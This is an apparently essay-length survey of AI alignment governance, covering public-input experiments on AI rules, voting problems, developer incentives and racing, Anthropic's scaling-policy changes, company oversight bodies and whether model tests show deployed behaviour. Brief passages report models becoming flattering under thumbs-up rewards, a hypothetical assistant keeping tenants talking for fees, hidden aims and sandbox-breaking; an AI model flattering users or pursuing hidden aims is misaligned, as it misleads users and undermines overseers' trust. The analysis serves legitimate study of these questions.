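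Whether people must actually carry out this process affects what alignment requires. Gabriel's 2020 paper explored three ways to identify fair principles. The first is to look for values that different moral traditions already share, such as human rights. The second is to work out what people would choose if they didn't know what position in society they would occupy. The third is to combine the views of actual people, as in a vote. The company could do the second by itself. If that is fair enough, its forty rules might qualify, and consulting the public would be useful only for checking its reasoning. If people must actually take part, participation is part of alignment, but supporters of the account then have to deal with the problems of real votes and institutions.

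### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

In 2023 Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* in the journal Science. Lazar describes it in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* as an argument against a narrow technical approach and for studying AI's risks within the social systems where people use it. At a later workshop reported by Stanford Ethics in Society, Lazar said the best hope for setting goals such as "safety" was to combine deep technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

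In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (AI Now Institute, 2025), Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over decisions about how much risk the public should accept, because governments have not agreed on any limits. Their main concern is the use of AI in defence and critical infrastructure.

They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should not expose people to more than about 100 deaths a year per million, roughly the risk of ordinary life. He also saw that adding up harm involves a choice of values. One person disabled for a year loses as many days as 365 people disabled for a day each, but many people would consider the first case worse. Starr thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ended with measuring the risk, and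 that society should decide whether to accept it.

By that standard, a developer that rates its own model "low risk" and then releases it has both assessed the risk and decided that it is acceptable. But Starr, who came from the nuclear industry, also suggested a limit himself, so experts can propose thresholds without deciding them. Khlaaf and Myers West regard existential risk from AI as speculative, but their point about authority does not depend on that view. MIRI, which takes existential risk very seriously, also wants governments to take the decision away from developers.

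### What happened when companies asked the public

The best-known experiment used Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written list of principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) praises the method because outsiders can read the list and argue about it, which is harder with the thousands of separate choices raters make. But the method doesn't determine who writes the list, and Steingrüber and Baum point out that either experts or the public could.

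In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help choose rules for an AI. In the project, called Collective Constitutional AI, participants voted online on proposed rules and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic edited the widely supported statements into a "public constitution", which shared about half its ideas with the company's own, and trained a research model on each constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* reports that the model trained on the public constitution performed as well as the other, or better.

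The result suggests that public input need not make a model worse. But the project was not much of a test of public authority, because Anthropic decided who took part, how to edit their statements and what to do with the result. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, the company said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its deployed models.

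OpenAI began in 2023 by offering grants of $100,000 each to ten teams to design democratic ways of setting rules for AI. It said it didn't intend the experiments to bind its decisions. By February 2025, it was running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a fuller attempt to connect public views to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. Each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about the limits of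 speech, including political and sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure offers limited reassurance. It compares people's judgements with one model's reading of the Model Spec, using prompts that OpenAI chose. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected that reading.

Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, an AI model suggested changes and tested whether they increased agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. The researcher noticed that people would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. The proposals then went to internal reviewers, who adopted some, deferred some and rejected others. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected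 what they had meant.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news item, lists a change OpenAI adopted on political content for broad audiences, and two proposals it did not adopt, on tailored political content and erotica. OpenAI had reasons for caution, such as its reviewers' worry about mass manipulation, which a person ranking four answers to a single prompt has no reason to consider. But the company also made the final decision on the questions where it and the public disagreed.

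The documented effect on deployed models is small. Anthropic added one principle, and OpenAI revised some of its written guidance. OpenAI's August report does not measure how the revisions changed any model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says the company is still investing in collective alignment and similar ways to collect public feedback.

### What a fair procedure leaves unrepaired

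Suppose a company did give the public real authority. Travis LaCroix, in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, explains why this would not be enough. He borrows an economic model of delegation in which a "principal", such as an employer, gives a task to an "agent", such as an employee. With an AI system as the agent, he identifies three "axes" along which alignment can fail:

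- **Objectives:** the goal that developers build into the system does not match what people really want from it.
- **Information:** people can't see or verify what the system is doing.
- **Principals:** the system serves some people's goals at the expense of others'.

LaCroix's main example is software that predicts where crime will happen. The police want to reduce crime, but the software learns from arrests, which reflect where officers have been more than where crime happens. It sends more officers to places that already had many, they make more arrests there, and the new figures seem to confirm the prediction. Besides being a failure of objectives, this is a failure of information and of principals, because the residents who suffer most have the least access to the software and the least power to correct it.

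Fixing one failure does not necessarily fix the others. Suppose tenants in the city elect an assembly whose authority no one disputes, and it decides fairly and unanimously that the housing assistant should help people keep their homes. The developer can't measure that goal directly, so it trains the model on tenants' ratings, and the model learns to give comforting answers. The assembly reads a hundred conversations in English and finds them good, unaware that the assistant gives worse advice in Somali. Another fair vote would not correct the ratings or reveal the problem in Somali.

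LaCroix uses this reasoning to argue that agreement on a fair process would not be enough for alignment. He values it because it can reduce conflict over authority, but he thinks the other two axes need their own institutions, such as regulators who set limits on objectives and independent organisations that evaluate models. Efforts to improve alignment along one axis can even worsen it along another. For instance, consulting more people may make the objective harder to specify.

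LaCroix expects alignment to become harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more varied groups of people. He presents this as a structural claim rather than a proven law. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is easier to align because its task is narrow and relatively few people have a direct stake in how it performs.

LaCroix's account supports the view that democratic control is part of what alignment means, but it doesn't solve the technical problem. He says an AI system has no values of its own, so he traces misalignment to badly specified objectives and to what people can't see. That explanation fits the arrest data better than it fits a model that acquires unwanted aims during training. He places much of the problem of unwanted aims on the information axis, but a model with a dangerous aim would still be dangerous if everyone could see the aim.

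### Unjust majorities and conflicting votes

A majority can choose unjust rules. Most residents of a city might want the housing assistant to give less help to recent immigrants, and a system that obeyed them would be a poor example of alignment. Supporters of democratic control can answer that legitimate institutions include rights and courts that limit the majority, but someone has to establish those limits before the vote. Steingrüber and Baum call a similar difficulty the bootstrapping problem. Every democratic procedure relies on norms, such as equal votes, that it cannot justify by itself. The best reply is probably that people can be surer of some norms than others. They may be confident that nobody should be denied a vote because of race, but unsure how frank an AI should be about a medical diagnosis.

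Requiring everyone to agree is one way to protect minorities, but larger groups have less in common, and a principle that everyone accepts, such as "be fair", may be too vague to train a model on. Someone then has to fill in the details, and the people who disagree with those details are again unprotected. Steingrüber and Baum favour combining public and expert judgement. For example, the public might identify the considerations that matter, and experts might add any that it missed.

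People who accept majority rule still have to choose how to count the votes. Suppose 100 residents vote on whether the housing assistant should refer a tenant facing eviction to a lawyer, give advice itself, or do both.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Refer | Both | Advise |
| 35 | Advise | Both | Refer |
| 25 | Both | Advise | Refer |

"Refer" has the most first choices. In a run-off between the top two, residents who ranked "Both" first switch to "Advise", which wins by 60 to 40. If residents compared the options in pairs, "Both" would beat "Refer" by 60 to 40 and "Advise" by 65 to 35. Each option therefore wins under a different democratic method. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions.

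Equal votes may not be fair either, since a tenant who could lose a home has more at stake than a resident who owns one. The AI & Humanity Lab talk *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* argues that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. That seems right, but people will disagree about whose claims are strongest.

A company's staff also have to combine different opinions, so these results don't favour leaving the decision to a company. The results do mean that whoever runs a vote should announce the method beforehand, so that they can't pick the one that gives the answer they want. In 2025, OpenAI largely avoided the difficulty of combining different opinions by focusing on preferences that participants shared.

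### Consultation without power

A company can also consult the public mainly to look responsible. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) describes a related danger, "alignment-washing", in which the alignment process creates a false impression of ethical compliance. Principles often conflict or need interpretation, and the people who compare a model's answers decide in practice which principle takes priority. When a patient asks about a frightening diagnosis, one rater may put reducing anxiety first and another may prefer a fuller answer. The paper compares these raters to judges and argues that they have too much discretion and too little scrutiny. The public could therefore write a constitution and still have little control over how a model applies it.

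This objection is to consultation without power, so supporters of democratic control can agree with it. They can test for power by asking whether the public could make the company do something it didn't already want to do. By that test, neither Anthropic's experiment nor OpenAI's amounted to democratic control, since each company could ignore the result. OpenAI did publish its data and discuss changes it had not adopted, which gives critics something specific to challenge. In the 2019 version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz went further, proposing formal channels for dissent before, during and after a decision about values. Laws that require outside audits could give such dissent some force.

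How people take part also affects what they can contribute. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an imagined AI model. The average answer was 40 words long, and the typical participant finished the survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes. These answers can show what people care about, but participants had little time to hear objections or change their minds. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) describes a proposal called Public Constitutional AI, in which citizens' assemblies would help to write the principles that AI systems must follow. Members of an assembly have more time to debate, but only a few people can take part.

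It also matters which public a company asks. Anthropic consulted only Americans. OpenAI's participants had to read English, and the 1,500 survey participants were all English-speaking online workers. Wa Nkongolo finds that governments emphasise different values, with fundamental rights prominent in the European Union and social stability in China. A company could offer different default behaviour in different countries, and OpenAI has suggested it may one day define several sets of defaults. But a government that censors its citizens might ask for a default that censors them too, and some of those citizens would have no say in it.

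Local rules are also inadequate when harm can cross borders. Tenants in one city can decide how formal their housing assistant should be without affecting anyone elsewhere. But if MIRI is right about the danger of superintelligence, building it would put everyone in the world at risk, and no institution lets them all vote on whether to build it.

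## Developers' incentives as part of the alignment problem

As long as the public has no vote on whether to build dangerous AI, companies decide, and they have their own interests. This is the starting point of the two-link argument, which concerns how well a model serves its developer and how well the developer serves the public. A model may serve its developer faithfully while the developer's interests diverge from the public's. Most technical alignment work strengthens the first link. If the second is weak, harm to the public can remain, and a more obedient model may even increase it.

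Suppose the developer of the city's housing assistant earns a fee for every conversation. Many tenants only need the phone number of a free lawyer, but the developer earns more if they keep coming back. A model that served the developer perfectly would therefore offer these tenants a little reassuring advice each day. By Christiano's definition, this model is aligned with its developer, but it leaves the tenants worse off than a model that served the developer badly and gave them the number at once.

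The argument is weaker for the disasters that MIRI fears, because no company wants a model to take control of its computers. But a company and the public can agree about a danger and still disagree about how long to wait. Suppose a three-month delay would cost a company $5 billion and remove a 1 per cent chance of an accident costing the world $2 trillion. On average, the delay saves the world $20 billion. If the company is worth $300 billion, its owners can't lose more than that, so the delay saves them only $3 billion on average. Even if they judge the risk correctly, waiting leaves them $2 billion worse off on average.

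### Paying for what can be counted

Interests can also diverge inside a company whose staff all mean well. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when someone has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, rewarding the measured tasks can draw effort away from the others. Their analysis gives a reason to pay teachers a flat salary instead of tying their pay to test scores, which measure only part of their work.

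Imagine a product team with ten weeks to divide between making an assistant more engaging and making it more honest. The company can count the minutes people spend with the assistant, so it pays a bonus for each week of work on engagement. It has no good measure of honesty, and the team works on honesty only out of professional pride. The team values its first week of work on honesty at $10,000, the second at $9,000, and so on down to $1,000 for the tenth.

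| Bonus for a week on engagement | Weeks on engagement | Weeks on honesty |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0 | 10 |
| $2,500 | 2 | 8 |
| $7,500 | 7 | 3 |
| $12,000 | 10 | 0 |

Each increase in the bonus takes time away from work on honesty, even though nobody has decided to make the assistant less honest. Holmström and Milgrom's analysis suggests paying a smaller bonus or giving the two tasks to different people. Separate teams would only partly solve the problem, because both would be changing the same model and a frank answer is sometimes less enjoyable.

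Training can have the same effect without any bonus, since it strengthens whatever the reward measures. OpenAI's GPT-4o became more flattering in 2025 after an update that based its reward partly on users' thumbs-up ratings.

But customers can give developers a commercial reason to prevent false answers. A law firm may cancel its subscription if it finds invented cases in its assistant's answers. Honesty is most at risk with users who can't check the answer, such as a tenant who has never read the housing law.

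### Why each of two companies continues

Competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage. Suppose companies A and B have each built a powerful model and don't know whether it is safe. Each can pause for more tests or continue. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second, and a higher number is better for the company.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
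| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and the same reasoning applies to B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both continue and get 1 each, even though each would get 3 if both paused.

A law could reverse the choice by imposing a penalty of more than 1 for continuing. With a penalty of 2, for example, continuing is worth 2 if the rival pauses and −1 if it doesn't, so pausing is better in both cases.

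Companies might also manage without one if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each company pauses until the other fails to, and then neither pauses again. The first company to stop pausing gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later round. A company therefore has no reason to stop pausing if each round matters to it at least a third as much as the one before. This no longer holds if a company can train a model in secret, or if winning one round gives it a lead that nobody can overturn.

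The payoffs are the companies' own, so harm to anyone else counts only if it affects the companies' profits or consciences. Two companies could also agree to pause for a bad reason, such as keeping prices high.

### Anthropic drops a promise

Anthropic has publicly explained a decision in terms similar to this game. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". The company removed that commitment from version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026.

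Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
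- **Competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither commitment applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when a company in the game would be expected to continue. Anthropic's reason is that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

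Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed the danger thresholds set in the old policy. For instance, models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that it was high. Governments had acted slowly. And one company might be unable on its own to meet the strictest requirements, such as protecting a model's weights from the most capable foreign intelligence services.

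These reasons fit a slightly different game. Suppose Anthropic's leaders would rather see both companies pause than race ahead alone, so continuing while the rival pauses is worth 2 to them instead of 4. They will then pause if they think the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to pause too. They lack assurance about the rival, and the commitment to match careful competitors makes sense as an attempt to provide that assurance. But if each company waits for strong evidence about the other before pausing, they may never pause.

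Outsiders can't easily tell why Anthropic develops frontier AI. A company that cares only about profit and one that sincerely believes the world is safer with it at the frontier will both keep going, and both can give the same explanation.

The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points to an "escape clause" in the policy's second version that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post argues that the old text was clearly presented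 as unconditional.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to view it more favourably. They note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise that the company would not honour. Version 3.0 also left existing safeguards in place and introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain why it went ahead. But a report in which Anthropic admits to high risk will alarm governments less than a pause would, and Williams and Freund fear that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

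### Products held back

Companies do sometimes hold back products. In 2022, Anthropic kept an early version of its Claude assistant from the public, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise, Anthropic announced that it would pause the general release of new advanced models. It also delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. The company planned to use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work and to better protect model weights. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called the move proactive and said no particular safety risk had prompted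 the training delay. He also wrote of "costly delays" in launching models.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on people's choices, including whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. He also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, that it sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force it to act.

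The cost of the November pause is hard to judge. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares, which it had listed on 19 November, rose on news of the pause. A share price can move for many reasons, but investors may reward caution because it protects a company's reputation or makes a disaster less likely.

If so, the payoff for pausing alone should be higher than it is in the game. Suppose it is 2 instead of 0. A company will now pause if its rival continues, because 2 is better than 1, but it will still continue if its rival pauses, because 4 is better than 3. One company will probably pause while the other continues, which leaves the public exposed to the one that continues.

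These cases are evidence against the claim that competition always outweighs caution. They are weaker evidence about what a company would do if it might permanently lose its lead by waiting. Anthropic also remained free to decide both whether to pause and when to resume. In an April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and in July it added that it would "strongly consider" doing so in cases the policy didn't cover.

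### Who can overrule the owners

OpenAI and Anthropic have both set up bodies that can, on paper, put safety ahead of profit. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and kept the power to appoint and remove its directors. Delaware's attorney general attached conditions to the deal, including that directors consider only OpenAI's mission on questions of safety and security, and that a committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model.

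The best-known test of the OpenAI nonprofit's power came in November 2023, before the restructuring, when its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal authority to remove him, but it could not run the company without the people who wanted him back. In 2024 OpenAI also planned to end the nonprofit's control. It dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so public officials seem to have been at least partly responsible for restraining the company. The new structure also has a weakness, because the foundation and the company started with almost the same directors.

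Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors and, over time, a majority. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that rivals already create. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers.

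But the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy, so the policy gave the trustees no power to veto the removal of the old promise. Anthropic also said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

There is no well-known case in which Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's safety committee forced their company to hold back a model that its executives wanted to release. The claim that these bodies restrain owners therefore rests mostly on their written powers. They may still have influence, because executives may avoid proposals that they expect these bodies to reject. Anthropic's trustees may find it harder to restrain owners now that the company has public shareholders.

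### Staff who report dangers

Trustees and directors can act only on what they know, and employees often learn of problems first. Until 2024, departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI abandoned the practice after journalists revealed it. Current and former employees of AI companies then published a letter asking for a right to warn the public. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them involved nothing illegal. A California law in force since January 2026 protects some staff who report catastrophic risks.

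The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lets staff anonymously report violations of the policy. At least one recipient of these reports must be an executive who does not work under the official in charge of the policy, and reports about that official can go to a board member. Anthropic promises to protect people from retaliation, to give the board quarterly updates, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public.

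The reporting channel is for breaches of the policy, so when Anthropic reduced its commitments in February, it left employees with fewer possible violations to report. An employee who thinks a release is reckless may have no violation to report. Anthropic has also reduced the information it promises regular-clearance staff, from the full Risk Reports in version 3.0 to minimally redacted copies in the July version, which promises the full text to at least 200 employees. Finally, an employee who owns shares may lose money if people believe their warning.

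### Institutions inside the machine

Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, draws on economics in a different way, comparing present training methods to a city without property rights or traffic laws, where police must correct every bad act. A better city would have rules that made it in people's interest to behave well. Similarly, Chai wants designers to build AI systems whose internal parts have incentives to keep one another in check.

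The system would have five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, which compete for computing resources. If the exploration module invents a plausible answer that conflicts with stored facts, the knowledge module detects the conflict, and the modules responsible receive fewer resources in later rounds. Over time, making things up should lose modules more resources than working out the truth. People would choose the modules, set the initial strength of the connections between them, and watch for warning signs, such as the rules module losing nearly all its resources.

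*Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed using such incentives between AI agents. In its example, two greedy agents share a cake. If the agent that cuts the cake must choose its slice last, it will cut equal slices out of self-interest.

Chai's proposal applies to the parts of a machine rather than to companies, and Chai presents no experiments showing that it would work. Chai strengthens the two-link argument mainly by conceding that designers have interests and blind spots too, writing that "the institution cannot be better than its designers". A company that profits from engagement could build all five modules and still set their costs to favour engagement.

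Chai's more modest aim, to make misalignment costly, detectable and correctable, is also useful for judging companies. Risk Reports and protected staff make a bad decision easier to detect, and a committee that can stop a release makes such a decision easier to correct. But none of these measures imposes much cost on a company that continues, and that cost is what changes a company's choice in the two-company game.

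### Corporate governance under a new name

Someone who holds the property view may object that this is an ordinary problem of corporate governance. Drug companies have reasons to hide side effects, and carmakers to skimp on brakes. Societies deal with this through liability, inspection and independent directors, without treating a company's incentives as part of its product. On this view, calling a company's greed "misalignment" renames an old problem without helping to solve it.

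A developer's incentives can enter an AI model through the choice of reward. If a developer rewards a model for keeping people talking, the model may learn to do so in ways that nobody at the company chose or would defend. The commercial aim then shapes the model's own behaviour, whereas a carmaker's hurry may make a brake worse without giving the brake a commercial aim.

Research on alignment may have a similar bias. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most did not define values and relied heavily on "preferences", such as which of two answers a person likes better. It also quotes a critic who argues that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". Preferences are easy for companies to collect, and a model that people prefer is easier to sell. But academics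 use preferences too, so commercial pressure is only one possible explanation for this reliance.

Calling a model "aligned" can help to sell it. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for its archives because the company claimed that its method aligned them with human values, although nobody had independently evaluated the method.

The reply shows that people who want to understand a model's behaviour should ask what its developer rewarded and why. It doesn't establish the constitutive thesis, because a cause of misalignment need not be part of what misalignment is. A greedy company might train an honest model because its customers pay for honesty, while a charity might accidentally train a model that flatters its users. Tobacco companies are also an exception to the carmaker comparison, because their product makes people want more of it. Societies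 eventually restrained those companies without developing a new theory of cigarettes, but only after decades in which the companies knew more about the harm than their customers did.

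## Whether testing a model can show that its deployment is aligned

Most of what the public can learn about an AI product's safety comes from tests of its model before release. On the property view, good results are evidence about every product built on that model. On the relational thesis, they are evidence only about the settings tested, and someone still has to show that a product resembles those settings.

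### An ordinary email

A phishing email tricks people into opening a harmful web page or file. It might warn an employee about an urgent deadline and ask them to click on a link. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that the text is just like a regular email's. The harm comes from the page behind the link, which a criminal doesn't have to show to a model when asking it to write the email. Developers could stop the model from helping only by making it refuse to write emails, and then honest businesses couldn't use it for marketing.

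Disinformation works in a similar way. A campaign against vaccines can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories, then add the misleading context itself. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people have to specify a context before they can ask whether a model is safe.

The two clinics described earlier got different behavior from the same weights. In the phishing example, the behavior is also the same, since the model writes an identical email for the criminal and the honest business. A tester could therefore know exactly what a model will write in every situation and still not know whether the result will be harmful.

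Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse, in which they include students getting a model to do their homework. They think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and attacks that trick a model. They see good reason to study the model itself when the concern is wrong legal or medical advice. They also make exceptions for two kinds of output that are a problem however they are used: sexual images of children, and copyrighted material that a model has memorised. At first they included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader objected. A model can't determine whether the person shown has consented, so it can avoid making such images only by refusing to make any intimate images. They consider that restriction worthwhile, unlike a refusal to write any emails.

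Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they say that aligning models is still useful. O'Keefe's point is also about where to intervene, not what a test can show. Fire-resistant doors make a house safer, but testing the doors doesn't show that the house is safe.

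Defenders of the property view can accept the phishing argument. By Christiano's definition, a model that writes the phishing email is aligned with the criminal who asked for it. The argument refutes only the claim that if a model is aligned, its use will be harmless.

### What 16 benchmarks leave out

Vishwarupe and colleagues, who devised the example of the clinics and the formula B = f(M, S, C), distinguish four levels at which people can collect evidence about alignment:

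- **Model:** what training did to the weights.
- **Response:** how good the model's replies are when testers fix the questions.
- **Interaction:** how the model behaves over a conversation, for instance whether it asks about an unclear request.
- **Deployment:** how the whole system works under an organisation's rules and supervision.

Testing a model can miss part of what its deployment does. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, has safeguards that block most biology research questions. When a question is blocked, Anthropic supplies an answer from a different model, Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Testing Fable's weights would not evaluate that answer.

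Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that most evidence comes from the response level, while people use it to make claims about deployment. To check this, they audited 16 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Two trained coders from outside the team read each benchmark's documentation and scored it on eight dimensions. These covered whether the benchmark measured how well a model

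- clarifies vague requests
- lets users steer how it works
- helps users check its answers
- remembers earlier turns
- builds a shared understanding
- does its part in repairing misunderstandings
- adapts to a particular user
- works within realistic rules and oversight

Benchmarks scored 0 if they did not measure the quality, 1 if they measured it partly, and 2 if they measured it explicitly.

The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 scores, or 93.8 per cent. Since most scores were 0, they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The reported kappa of 0.87 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 52 per cent of the scores:

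(0.938 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.87

None of the 16 benchmarks measured whether a model helps users check its answers. Only one received any credit for measuring whether users can steer the model, and that credit was partial. Even WildBench, which draws its tasks from more than a million real conversations, grades only single replies.

The result for checking is not entirely clear-cut. One coder gave a benchmark called HELM a 1 for its measures of explanation, but the two coders settled on 0 because those measures were meant for researchers, not users. Vishwarupe and colleagues took their dimensions from research on how people work with computers, and they accept that another field's list would give a different audit. A bigger limitation is that none of the 16 benchmarks is designed to find hidden aims, so we can conclude little from the audit about the simulated scenarios that Anthropic uses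 to look for them.

### One prompt, three results

The researchers also ran an experiment, because an unmeasured quality might not matter. They gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical questions under each of four system prompts, which produced 180 transcripts. The first prompt gave no special instructions. Of the others, one told the model to clarify the request before answering, another to propose a plan and wait for approval, and the third to state its confidence and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer. The coders didn't know which prompt had produced each transcript.

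Twelve of the 15 questions left out information that mattered. For those 12, the table gives the average score, out of 2, for helping the user check the answer.

| Model | Plain | Clarify first | Plan and confirm | Support checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The prompt that asked for help with checking gave Opus 4.7 a perfect score but made no difference to GPT-4o. Llama 4 Scout did best with the plain prompt, although the differences between its scores could be due to chance. A clinic therefore can't assume that a scaffold that works with one model will work with the next, so testing either the model or the scaffold alone would be inadequate.

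Each average comes from only 12 transcripts, no real users took part, and the coders scored only three of the eight dimensions. They rescored every transcript after meeting to tighten the definitions. The GPT-4o result is hard to reconcile with an example in the same paper, from outside the experiment, in which GPT-4o responds to the checking prompt with a confidence level, its assumptions and several ways to verify the answer.

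The experiment also gives the property view some support. Opus 4.7 offered about as much help with checking on complete questions as on questions that left something out, and Vishwarupe and colleagues describe such behaviour as a learned disposition. The way a model responds to prompts is also a trait, which testers can measure by trying several prompts.

### A limit that holds in every setting

Vishwarupe and colleagues show that people can't work out a deployed system's behaviour from its model alone. But people seldom need to know exactly how a system will behave. They need to know that it will stay within acceptable limits. An engineer who certifies a bridge for 40 tonnes doesn't know which lorries will cross it. In the same way, testers could take the range R of scaffolds and contexts from the earlier definition of alignment and set a limit, L, on the harm h(B) that behaviour B causes:

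If h(f(M, S, C)) ≤ L for every pair (S, C) in R, then no deployment within R causes more harm than L.

A bound like this would justify a claim about untested deployments. Testers would have to state R in advance, and an operator would need to be able to tell whether a particular deployment fell inside R.

Proofs about large networks are so hard to obtain that testers would usually have to support a bound by sampling settings. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) comes close to doing this. It compares models' safety scores with and without several scaffolds, using equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin. A scaffold with several agents changed the average score by less than 2 percentage points. A ReAct scaffold, in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools, also had little effect.

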